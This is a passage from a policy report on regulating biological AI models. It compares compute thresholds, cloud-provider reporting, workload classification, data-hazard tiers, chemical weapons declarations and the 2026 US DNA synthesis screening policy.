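Most of the recent bills would keep the duty on developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would protect developers from sudden changes, but the threshold would be slow to adjust if better methods let them build dangerous models with less compute.

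A newer bill drops the fixed threshold. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a proposal to give the government mandatory access to any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks posing serious risks to security, the economy or public health. This closely resembles the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. It could cover a small biological model, but the developer might not know that the law applied until someone had tested the model. A federal board would develop the tests and periodically review them.

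The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026, has a better chance of passing than most. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act would require incident reports, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary with the developer's size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the act would also bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The Belfer report recommends that Congress override state laws only if it replaces them with a federal standard that is at least as protective on testing, transparency and incident reporting for biological risks.

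In September, Obernolte hoped to have a committee hearing in November and a combined package ready for a House vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form the Democrats' work on AI will take.

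Some members of Congress still want checks on cloud customers. Representative Josh Gottheimer's January 2026 draft, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would make American cloud companies determine whether "specified foreign entities" are using data centres in the United States to train AI models. That would address a gap in the November remote access rule, under which a Chinese company needs no licence to rent chips in Virginia. Because the draft applies based on who the customer is and whether it is training a model, it would not cover an American training a model on virus data. In June, Axios' *Gottheimer and Moolenaar roll out AI cloud security bill* (2026) reported a cloud security bill from Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican.

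### The Belfer Center's plan

The Belfer report, which Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall and J. Michael McQuade published in August 2026, proposes a wider set of duties. It calls for a federal framework covering advanced models and automated laboratories that exceed what the Belfer Center's summary calls "defined compute and biological capability thresholds". It gives no numbers for either threshold.

The plan would let a federal agency regulate models that fall below the general compute threshold if they had certain biological capabilities or were trained on biological data. One test would be whether a model could help non-experts overcome a lack of tacit knowledge. This addresses Newsom's objection, but it could cover many academic developers. The report cites a review by the research group Epoch AI of about 370 biological AI models, in which fewer than 3% of the models' publications described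 any safeguards. The agency would therefore be regulating many developers who have never done this kind of assessment, or at least have never published one.

The Belfer plan would also require cloud providers, AI developers and research institutions to report "material biological safety incidents", such as evidence of malicious misuse, unauthorized access to sensitive models or the failure of a safeguard. An agency would keep the reports in a secure database and could fine those who failed to comply. The plan suggests giving this role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that now tests models only by agreement with their developers.

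A law can require providers to report evidence without requiring them to look for it. Under existing federal law, for example, online services must report child sexual abuse material they find but needn't search for it. A similar rule would let a cloud provider respect its customers' confidentiality until something came to its attention, for instance through a complaint or a security investigation. It would also carry less constitutional risk than ordering providers to search private files. But a provider that rarely sees its customers' work would rarely have anything to report. Congress would still need to define "material" and add an exception to the Stored Communications Act.

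### Investors who must report

In October 2026 the Treasury Department proposed extending its outbound-investment notices to biotechnology. Under the existing programme, American investors must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing certain deals with companies tied to China that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum computing. The rules forbid some investments, including those in companies developing models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences. The programme began under emergency powers, but in December 2025 Congress gave it a statutory basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, so the Treasury has a much clearer mandate to demand these notices than the Commerce Department had for its 2024 survey of AI developers. But the notices concern who owns and finances a foreign company, so they wouldn't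 identify a customer who rented chips but had no American investor.

### Who falls between the two routes

Suppose an American university laboratory rents chips to train a protein model with 3 × 10^23 operations. SB 1047 would not have required the cloud provider to check the laboratory, the Senate bill would have exempted the laboratory as a US person, and the model is far below the California, New York and EU thresholds. Of the plans described here, the Belfer Center's would cover the laboratory most clearly. The laboratory is probably harmless, so the case for regulating it depends on whether someone else could misuse the model after release.

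Someone who downloads a public model and removes its safeguards is harder to reach. The company that trained the model may have published every required report, but it can't see what happens on other people's machines. If that company is abroad, a state may also have trouble collecting a fine, even though the Belfer Center notes that California's law isn't expressly limited to companies based in the state. The Senate bill would have covered the person who changed the model, because its definition of a developer included anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, with no minimum amount of compute for the change. But officials would have had no way of knowing about that person without a self-report.

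When a beginner seeks weapons help from a company's chatbot, the developer is the right party to report it, but present laws mostly require developers to report on their models. Officials may learn from a developer's published assessment that the chatbot could help such a user, but not that a particular person has spent three weeks asking about toxins. A duty to report serious attempts that the company blocked would give officials that information, and it would need no compute threshold. It would also send private conversations to the government, so legislators would have to distinguish a student's morbid question from a real attempt, which is much harder than counting computing operations.

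## What a cloud provider could see of a biological AI model

How useful a provider's count of operations would be for biology depends on how much compute biological AI models need and what else the provider could learn about them. Several developers have published enough figures to check how much compute their models need.

### Converting operations into chips, days and dollars

The estimates so far are based on a chip like Nvidia's H100 performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and renting for $3 an hour. It completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^23 operations take about 69,000 chip-hours (100 chips for 29 days) and cost about $208,000. At the same rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $208 million. Rental prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract. At $2 an hour, 10^23 operations would cost about $139,000, and at $5 an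 hour about $347,000.

The cost estimate depends as much on the assumed chip speed as on the price. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) calculates that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations. That implies about 2.1 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, roughly half the speed assumed here. At that speed, the cost of 10^23 operations would rise to about $390,000.

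A fairly modest cluster could perform 10^23 operations at either speed. One just under the November 2026 export threshold would need a little less than four days at the faster speed and about a week at the slower one.

### The compute behind published models

Evo 2 is a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a Californian research organization, built with Stanford University, Nvidia and others. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues estimate in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that training the largest version took 2.25 × 10^24 operations. That version has 40.3 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA, so the estimate matches the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

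According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, the company trained its protein model of the same name with more than 10^24 operations, which it believed was the most compute ever used for a biological model. Training Evo 2 later took about twice as much.

The table converts the figures for these and three other models, using the speed and price assumed above. The figure for the smaller Evo 2 comes from the rule of thumb, and the others come from Brixi and colleagues.

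| Model | Subject | Training operations | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | 1,560,000 | $4.7 million |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 743,000 | $2.2 million |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6.0 × 10^23 | 417,000 | $1.3 million |
| Evo 2, "7B" version | DNA | 9.4 × 10^22 | 65,000 | $195,000 |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.26 × 10^22 | 8,750 | $26,000 |

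The first three models each took more than 10^23 operations to train, the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models. Evo 2 and ESM3 also exceeded 10^24, the figure in the Treasury's investment rules. None reached the European Union's 10^25 or the 10^26 in California's and New York's laws. Evo 2 would have needed 44 times as much compute to reach 10^26.

Small details can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. The "7B" version of Evo 2 has 6.5 billion parameters, which puts it just below 10^23 operations, but rounding to 7 billion would put it just above. For ESM3, the rule of thumb gives only 4.5 × 10^23 operations if the model learned from 771 billion tokens, the number that Brixi and colleagues list. The likeliest explanation for the gap is that this number counts each token once, while the model went through its data more than once. A regulator would have to make clear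 that repeated passes count.

A provider's estimate from chip-hours would be even rougher. Evo 1 trained for two weeks on 64 chips and another two weeks on 128, according to *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*. That is about 64,500 chip-hours, more than seven times the number in the table, probably because the chips were slower or less fully used than the table assumes. A provider that applied the table's speed to the hours on its bill would have estimated 9.3 × 10^22 operations, which is almost at the threshold, when Evo 1 actually used about an eighth of the threshold amount.

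Few biological models are close to these sizes. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded the order's threshold and that over a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. It also found that training compute for such models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. At that rate, the threshold would soon have covered many more models, but a later Epoch AI analysis found that growth had slowed after 2021. Evo 2, released in 2025, used less than four times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B, a 2023 model.

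A threshold based on compute would also tend to miss specialized protein models, whatever they could do. These models, which include AlphaFold, predict particular properties such as a protein's shape. According to Epoch AI, the largest of them use about a tenth as much training compute as the largest protein language models, such as ESM3.

### What Amazon could have known about Evo 2

According to Nvidia, Arc trained the largest Evo 2 model on 2,048 H100 chips in DGX Cloud, an Nvidia service that runs on Amazon's machines. At the assumed speed, training would have taken about 32 days on those chips. The 2023 order required owners to report a cluster if its maximum speed reached a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, and this cluster's maximum was about 2% of that.

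Amazon's direct customer was presumably Nvidia, and Arc was Nvidia's partner. A reporting duty would have to specify whether Amazon or Nvidia should report, because otherwise each might assume the other had done it, or Amazon might report Nvidia.

Whichever company had the reporting duty would have known a good deal about its customers. Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to find out what they normally collect. Providers have each customer's name, payment details, chip-hours, internet addresses and connection times. To keep the machines working, they also measure power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are.

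A provider can estimate compute from these records in two ways. It can multiply the chips' maximum speed by the hours rented and an assumed rate of use, or work from measurements of what the chips actually did. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total compute is useful even if the provider knows nothing else, because no single job can have used more than the total.

The pattern of use also gives clues about the type of work. In a large training run, thousands of chips typically work at a steady rate for weeks, exchanging data with each other in regular patterns but sending little to the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, constantly exchanges data with its users over the internet.

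But Amazon could not have learned from the records that Evo 2 was a biological model. Brixi and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V3, a general language model, took 3.28 × 10^24 operations to train, less than one and a half times as many as Evo 2, so the two bills might have looked similar. The amount of data would not have identified the model either. Evo 2's training collection contains about 8.8 trillion letters of DNA, which would fill roughly nine terabytes at one byte per letter, but a dataset of that size could just as easily be text or video.

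The customer's name might have helped the provider, since anyone can look up the Arc Institute and find that it does biology. A name is most useful for well-known institutions with nothing to hide, and even then it may not show what a model is for. A large drug company might be training a protein model or a chatbot for its sales staff.

A cloud provider would find a model's purpose even harder to infer. Brixi and colleagues trained their public model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so that it would be of little use for designing human viruses. Their tests found that it did perform poorly on those viruses. Excluding those genomes was probably the project's most important safety decision, but it would have made almost no difference to the cloud bill.

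### Research on classifying workloads

Researchers have tried to learn more about a customer's work without looking at code or data, which they call workload classification. Heim and colleagues describe early research in which a program was 95% accurate at telling apart AI jobs that used ten different model designs. They warn that a 5% error rate may still be far too high if each mistake could send an innocent customer's name to a regulator.

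Newer systems do better on a simpler task, deciding whether a chip is training a model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine standard readings from Nvidia chips, including temperature, power draw and memory use. Collecting them exposes no customer data and doesn't slow the chip down. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip.

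Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a chip with a probe clamped around its power cable. They recorded five seconds at a time while the chip trained or ran 17 public language models or did something else, such as ordinary computing or sitting idle. Their program sorted the recordings into three groups (training a model, running one, or neither) with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. An inspector could use such a probe without trusting the operator's own readings, but somebody would have to install it.

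Another approach starts from the work an operator has declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current a chip drew during permitted work, then looked for current that didn't match, so the system needed no examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short intervals that contained undeclared training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson tested a single chip and one small language model, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work in a large data centre.

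Even very accurate classification can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 jobs, 20 of which are large training runs, with a program that is right 98% of the time. The program would flag nearly all of the 20, along with about 200 other jobs. The provider could remove most of these false alarms by checking only customers with hundreds of chips, which is one reason to combine classification with a compute threshold.

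None of these systems is designed to identify the subject of the training. Evo 2 has an unusual internal design that might leave a recognizable trace in the readings, but ESM3 is a transformer, the same basic design as most chatbots. Recognizing a transformer would not reveal whether it was being trained on proteins or French. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) listed reliable, privacy-preserving workload classification as an unsolved problem. The 2026 results make substantial progress on identifying training workloads, but not on identifying which of them involve biology.

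A customer might instead prove something about its work to a provider or regulator without revealing the rest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how secure areas inside a chip could make this possible. For example, an institute like Arc might prove that it had left a certain dataset out of training. Many modern chips already have such areas, but Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these proofs in commercial use. The method also needs the customer's cooperation, and somebody would first have to decide which datasets mattered.

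### Using a model that already exists

The user governments most fear may never train a large model, and running one takes far less compute. *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model* describes running the smaller Evo 2 on a rented Microsoft machine with a single H100. At $3 an hour, that chip costs $72 a day. It would have to run continuously for almost eight years to complete 10^23 operations.

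Building on existing models can also be cheap. *Evolutionary profiles for protein fitness prediction* describes EvoIF, a harmless research model that predicts how well altered proteins will work. Its developers left two existing protein models unchanged and trained only some added parts, which took four chips about five hours. Twenty chip-hours cost about $60 and amount to roughly 3 × 10^19 operations, less than a three-thousandth of the 10^23 threshold. Most of the compute behind EvoIF's abilities went into the earlier models, and a provider could not tell that from EvoIF's bill.

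Someone using a model with public weights may not need a cloud provider. Arc released Evo 2's weights, code and training data, and EvolutionaryScale released a small version of ESM3 with 1.4 billion parameters. That version needs roughly three gigabytes of memory at standard precision, so it could fit on many home computers.

Public weights also weaken a developer's precautions. Brixi and colleagues left viruses out of Evo 2's training data as a protection, but they caution that further training might undo it. The Belfer Center reports that other researchers used further training to restore some of the ability missing from Evo 1, whose developers had taken a similar precaution.

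A scientist adapting a public biological model, or a novice using a chatbot, would use far too little compute to reach a threshold designed for training runs. Lowering that threshold from 10^26 to 10^23 operations would therefore mainly add developers to the register.

### The case for a threshold anyway

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these limits. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, while some trained with a lot are harmless. They defend compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

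Compute suits that role because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test, and checking the estimate doesn't require a biologist. Heim and colleagues add that new abilities and their risks are likely to appear first in models that use a lot of compute. If so, reports on the largest training runs would give officials some warning before the same abilities became cheap to develop.

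Warning time shrinks as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years. Heim and Koessler accept that such gains could weaken the link between a fixed threshold and the risk it represents.

This has already become a problem for the 10^26 threshold. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders' estimates of training compute had typically been too high. If Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were among the models below 10^26, the best-known compute threshold would have missed models that, judging by Anthropic's own assessment of their weapons risk, are the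 kind the CBRN clause describes.

The statement suggests that legislators who wanted to cover leading chatbots would need a lower number or a second test, though Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit of 10^25, as in Europe, would probably cover many more leading chatbots, but still none of the biological models in the table.

### Triggers based on data

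A reporting duty could instead apply to anyone who trains a model on certain biological data. The 2023 order's lower threshold for biological sequences did this in part, but "biological" is broad enough to cover both yeast genes and dangerous viruses.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield et al., 2026) proposes sorting data by hazard, with stricter controls for more hazardous data. The Belfer Center describes a related plan with five levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Most data would remain open. At the highest level, scientists could analyse the data only inside a secure computing environment, and the government would review the results.

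Such an environment would largely solve the cloud provider's problem, because the operator would have approved each customer for a particular level of data and so would know what kind of data the customer was using. Bloomfield and colleagues also propose barring customers from taking away the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Large training runs might need special clusters or a partnership with a major cloud company. In a partnership, the cloud company would have both the compute records and the hazard level of the data.

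Evidence from Evo 2 supports this approach, since leaving out one category of data made the model much worse at one category of task. However, the plan the Belfer Center describes covers only a small set of newly generated data, because nobody can recall data that scientists have already downloaded. The plan would limit future models more than it would limit what people can build now.

### Triggers based on tests

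Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring whether it could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue for responsibilities that increase as a model crosses defined capability thresholds. They also stress that the risk depends on the user's expertise, intentions and laboratory access, which no test of the model alone can measure.

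Somebody would first have to develop the tests for biological models. In *Bio x AI*, a collection of proposals from the Federation of American Scientists, Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose noted that there was no public evidence of anyone testing biological tools for dangerous abilities. They proposed a federal programme costing $2 million a year, plus $10 million a year for a secure place to try out the tests. Brixi and colleagues have since published safety tests of Evo 2, but they too say that few examples exist. A tool's useful and dangerous abilities are also often the same, so a tool that scores poorly on a test of dangerous abilities may be worse for vaccine research too.

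A model also can't be tested until it exists, which is too late for a cloud provider deciding whom to report. Testing is better suited to a duty on developers, such as the Belfer Center's proposal that they assess the risks of a powerful biological model before releasing its weights.

Companies that offer biological models through an online service could also report, because they can see users' requests, which a cloud provider normally can't. The Belfer Center cites experts who told the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization, that even the number or pattern of requests could be a warning sign. The company could then ask for more identification, refuse the request or contact the police. But scientists often want the model itself. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website, then gave eligible academic researchers access to the weights after complaints.

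### Asking the customer

The easiest trigger to apply is a question about what the customer plans to do. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers who rent enough chips for a large training run to declare their plans, compare the answers with the pattern of use, and follow up when the two don't match. A check like Kimpson's might expose a customer who claimed to be running a model while training one, but it would not expose a customer who claimed to be training a chatbot while training a protein model.

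Another proposal in the FAS collection, by Oliver Crook of the University of Oxford, would have scientists declare their work to their own institutions. At each stage of a project, they would complete a checklist covering the model's size, compute, training data, intended use and any known potential for misuse. A small committee would review the checklist and could ask for changes to the plan. The committee could read the code and question the scientists, so it would be much better placed than a cloud provider to notice a problem. However, no committee would review the work of someone outside an institution.

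A provider could require anyone renting more than 69,000 chip-hours for one project to declare whether the training data were mainly biological sequences. Only those who answered yes would have to complete a fuller report. Thousands of customers might have to answer, but it would take each of them a minute, and judging by Epoch AI's count, few would answer yes. Arc would have answered yes for Evo 2, but the researchers who ran the model on a single chip would not have been asked.

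## Reporting and customer checks for chemicals and synthetic DNA

A chemical plant knows what it makes, and a company that synthesizes DNA to order has to read each sequence to make it, whereas cloud providers mostly have to guess what a customer's computing is for. The United States already requires chemical plants to report some of their production. By October 2027, DNA suppliers that want to sell to federally funded researchers will have to screen orders and verify customers.

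### What chemical plants declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons. It also requires member states to declare certain activities of their civilian chemical industries and to admit inspectors from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). American companies send their declarations to BIS, which also issues the export rules on AI chips.

The rules divide chemicals into three published lists, called schedules, and a large class of carbon-based chemicals that appear on none of them.

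| Class | Civilian uses | Who must declare | Which sites inspectors may visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Very few, mostly in research and medicine | Facilities making more than 100 grams a year in total | All that declare |
| Schedule 2 | Inks, flame retardants, insecticides | Sites with a plant that makes, processes or consumes more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 metric ton, depending on the chemical | Those above ten times the declaration threshold |
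| Schedule 3 | Plastics, batteries, toiletries | Sites with a plant that makes more than 30 metric tons of one chemical | Those making more than 200 metric tons |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Very many, including acetone | Sites making more than 200 metric tons in total, with a lower threshold for some kinds | Those making more than 200 metric tons |

Companies file declarations every year. Under BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals*, a site must declare if one of its plants exceeded the threshold in any of the past three years or is expected to exceed it next year. BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals* also requires 15 days' notice before a site starts certain production it left out of its yearly forecast.

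The chemical regulations specify how to count quantities toward a reporting threshold, including quantities in mixtures. For example, a plant that makes 800 kilograms of a Schedule 2 chemical with a one-ton threshold and consumes 300 kilograms of it has nothing to declare, because BIS counts production and consumption separately. The 2023 AI order gave no similar guidance on when training data counted as "primarily" biological.

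A March 2025 notice in the Federal Register estimates that 725 businesses file these forms. BIS's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2019) put the number at 779 and the total work at 14,813 hours a year, or about 19 hours per business. The quarterly AI reports that BIS proposed in 2024 would have taken each company about 330 hours.

### Inspections and penalties

OPCW inspectors can check a declaration on site, with BIS officials as their hosts. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, the OPCW gives the US government at least 120 hours' notice, according to the eCFR. Under BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, a company can expect BIS to seek a warrant if it doesn't consent within four hours of receiving its own notice. Inspectors may look at production equipment, read records, interview staff and take samples. At most sites, they mainly want to confirm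 that nobody is secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals.

The fines for breaking the chemical rules are modest. eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* gives a maximum of $48,119 for refusing an inspection and $9,624 for failing to file a report or keep records. According to BIS's *Enforcement*, each day of refusal is a separate violation, and a knowing violation can bring up to a year in prison. The fine for not reporting is close to the $10,000 maximum under the Defense Production Act, so the chemical rules are stronger mainly because inspectors can visit the plant and test what is in the tanks.

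### Why the chemical rules apply inside the country

Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998 to carry out the treaty, and a 1999 executive order directed the Commerce Department to write the regulations. They apply to all persons and facilities in the United States except certain government sites, according to *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A plant in Ohio that sells only to customers in Ohio must file a declaration if it makes enough of a listed chemical. BIS doesn't need to show that a foreigner is involved or that the plant knows of any plan to make a weapon.

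In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the 1998 act's criminal ban on chemical weapons to a woman who had put irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox. The Court didn't think Congress had clearly meant the ban to cover ordinary local crimes. The decision didn't change the act's declaration duties.

Congress probably wouldn't need a treaty to pass a similar law for compute, because cloud computing is plainly interstate commerce. The main benefit of a treaty is that other countries impose the same duties, so a chemical company gains little by moving its plant from one member state to another. Without a treaty for compute, a cloud customer might easily avoid American rules by renting chips abroad.

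### What compute lacks

Compute has no equivalent of the schedules, because nobody has agreed on a list of dangerous calculations. The closest proposal is Bloomfield and colleagues' plan to sort biological data by hazard.

The thresholds within Schedule 2 differ by a factor of a thousand, as did the 2023 executive order's two thresholds for AI models. Computing operations are as easy to count as kilograms, but the count is less informative because it doesn't show the subject of the work, whereas each chemical threshold applies to a named substance or a published list.

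The unlisted organic chemicals are a closer parallel. They account for most of the declarations BIS receives, and a company has to give only a production range and site details. BIS learns where the large plants are, much as it would have learned the location and capacity of large computing clusters under its 2024 proposal. Inspectors can search a chemical plant for a forbidden substance, but there's no comparable test for a data centre.

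Even the chemical rules would probably miss a lone non-expert. Someone secretly making a small amount of a weapon at home would be committing a serious crime, but the amount would be below most thresholds, and the person wouldn't file a form anyway. The declarations are meant to stop governments and companies from turning civilian plants to military use.

### How DNA suppliers screen orders

A laboratory can send a genetic sequence to a supplier and order DNA or RNA made to match it. Many suppliers compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If the sequence matches something worrying, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

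Private companies began developing such checks after scientists chemically synthesized a virus in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Many suppliers now follow a common protocol written by an industry group, but membership is voluntary. Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA company, calls this an honor system in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays some orders, he points out, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale.

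The 2023 AI order that created the compute reports also covered synthetic DNA. It led to a 2024 framework that made DNA screening a condition of federal research money, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on November 5, 2026. It will take effect in stages over 340 days. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its main terms. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from "Adherent Suppliers". (A benchtop synthesizer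 is a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory.)

To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers and send every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, through a screening service approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must keep records for at least eight years, four times as long as the 2024 cloud proposal would have required. The Department of Health and Human Services will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance under the 2024 framework, but NIST will now test both suppliers and screening services with simulated attacks.

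The screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. A vaccine laboratory that regularly works on a dangerous virus might therefore appear in FBI files because of legitimate orders. NIST still has to write the reporting procedures, which will largely determine whether the FBI gets a few useful reports or many defensive ones, as critics say happens in banking.

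New benchtop machines must block any job that an approved service hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. A cloud provider would find it very hard to do the same, because it would have to inspect and understand a customer's program before running it.

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchasing. The government can also treat false statements about compliance as fraud.

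### What the policy leaves out

The policy covers only recipients of federal research money. NTI quotes a passage saying officials should apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but nothing in the policy enforces this. Suppliers that serve federally funded laboratories may screen everyone because running two systems is awkward, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A non-expert working alone is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy would affect that person only if their supplier screened all its customers.

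*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes the journal *Science*'s interviews with biosecurity experts who saw other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but worried that it exempts sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides from screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines. She also pointed out that scientists can alter DNA without ordering any.

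Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have enough money for its new work. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", so the approved screening services that suppliers need could be delayed. A future administration could also revise or drop the policy.

### Bills that would cover every buyer

Congress could remove the funding limit by regulating suppliers directly. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill, would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would have federal agencies set up a national system. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* names the bill's sponsors as Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and mentions a narrower House bill from August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan. A California bill, AB 1864, would impose similar duties within the state.

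NTI wants Congress to combine the House and Senate proposals early in 2027. The combined bill would cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, including their sales abroad. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules, and NIST would test screening services against sequences designed with AI.

Federal agencies already regulate who may possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the statutes behind those rules might support part of this. *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, suggests that Congress clarify whether officials can use those statutes to regulate DNA synthesis outside federally funded research. The statutes would be a more natural legal basis for this than the Defense Production Act was for reports on AI models, because they are about dangerous biological materials.

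Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening and for records that would let investigators trace an order, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. AI companies have an obvious interest in a rule whose costs fall on somebody else, which ChinaTalk counts as one of the rule's advantages. But major DNA companies, which would have to pay for it, have also endorsed legislation.

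The British government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would make screening compulsory in the EU. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count, so American rules alone would leave many suppliers unregulated. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers might adopt screening anyway to keep access to American customers. This incentive could partly make up for the lack of a treaty, but it would have little effect on suppliers that don't sell to Americans.

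### DNA orders and rented chips compared

A DNA order is much closer to a biological weapon than a rented chip is. Someone training a biological AI model would still have to use the model, choose a design, order the DNA and do the laboratory work. Nearly all the beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial failed to complete the core tasks, even though Active Site had supplied the DNA. A real attacker who wanted to build a virus would have to get the DNA first. Chemicals subject to declaration vary more in how close they are to a weapon, since some Schedule 1 chemicals are weapons in themselves, while acetone is many steps away from one.

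Nearly all the customers are innocent in each case, but the checks affect them differently. DNA screening compares every order with a database and flags the few that match, while a compute threshold selects customers only by order size. A mistaken DNA match might delay a researcher's work and require some explanation, although under the new policy the order could also be referred to the FBI.

The warning signs are clearer for DNA as well. If a sequence matches a dangerous virus, the supplier can ask whether the customer's laboratory works on that virus and has suitable facilities, then check the answer with the institution. A large order for chips gives the supplier nothing so specific to ask about. DNA suppliers have less of an advantage when the sequence is new. Gammack warns that AI can help someone redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles the known one.

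Reporting duties also raise fewer legal problems for DNA suppliers than for cloud providers. A DNA customer shares the sequence for the supplier to read and use. A court applying *Chatrie* would therefore probably be less likely to treat a duty to report suspicious orders as a search than a duty to inspect a cloud customer's files. The Stored Communications Act probably wouldn't apply either, because a DNA company sells a physical product.

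By contrast, the government could copy the funding condition for compute by requiring federally funded researchers to rent large amounts of computing power only from providers that verify their customers. That might cover a university laboratory training a protein model, which most of the AI bills would have missed. But like the DNA policy, it would not cover private companies or lone attackers.

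### Checking DNA instead of compute

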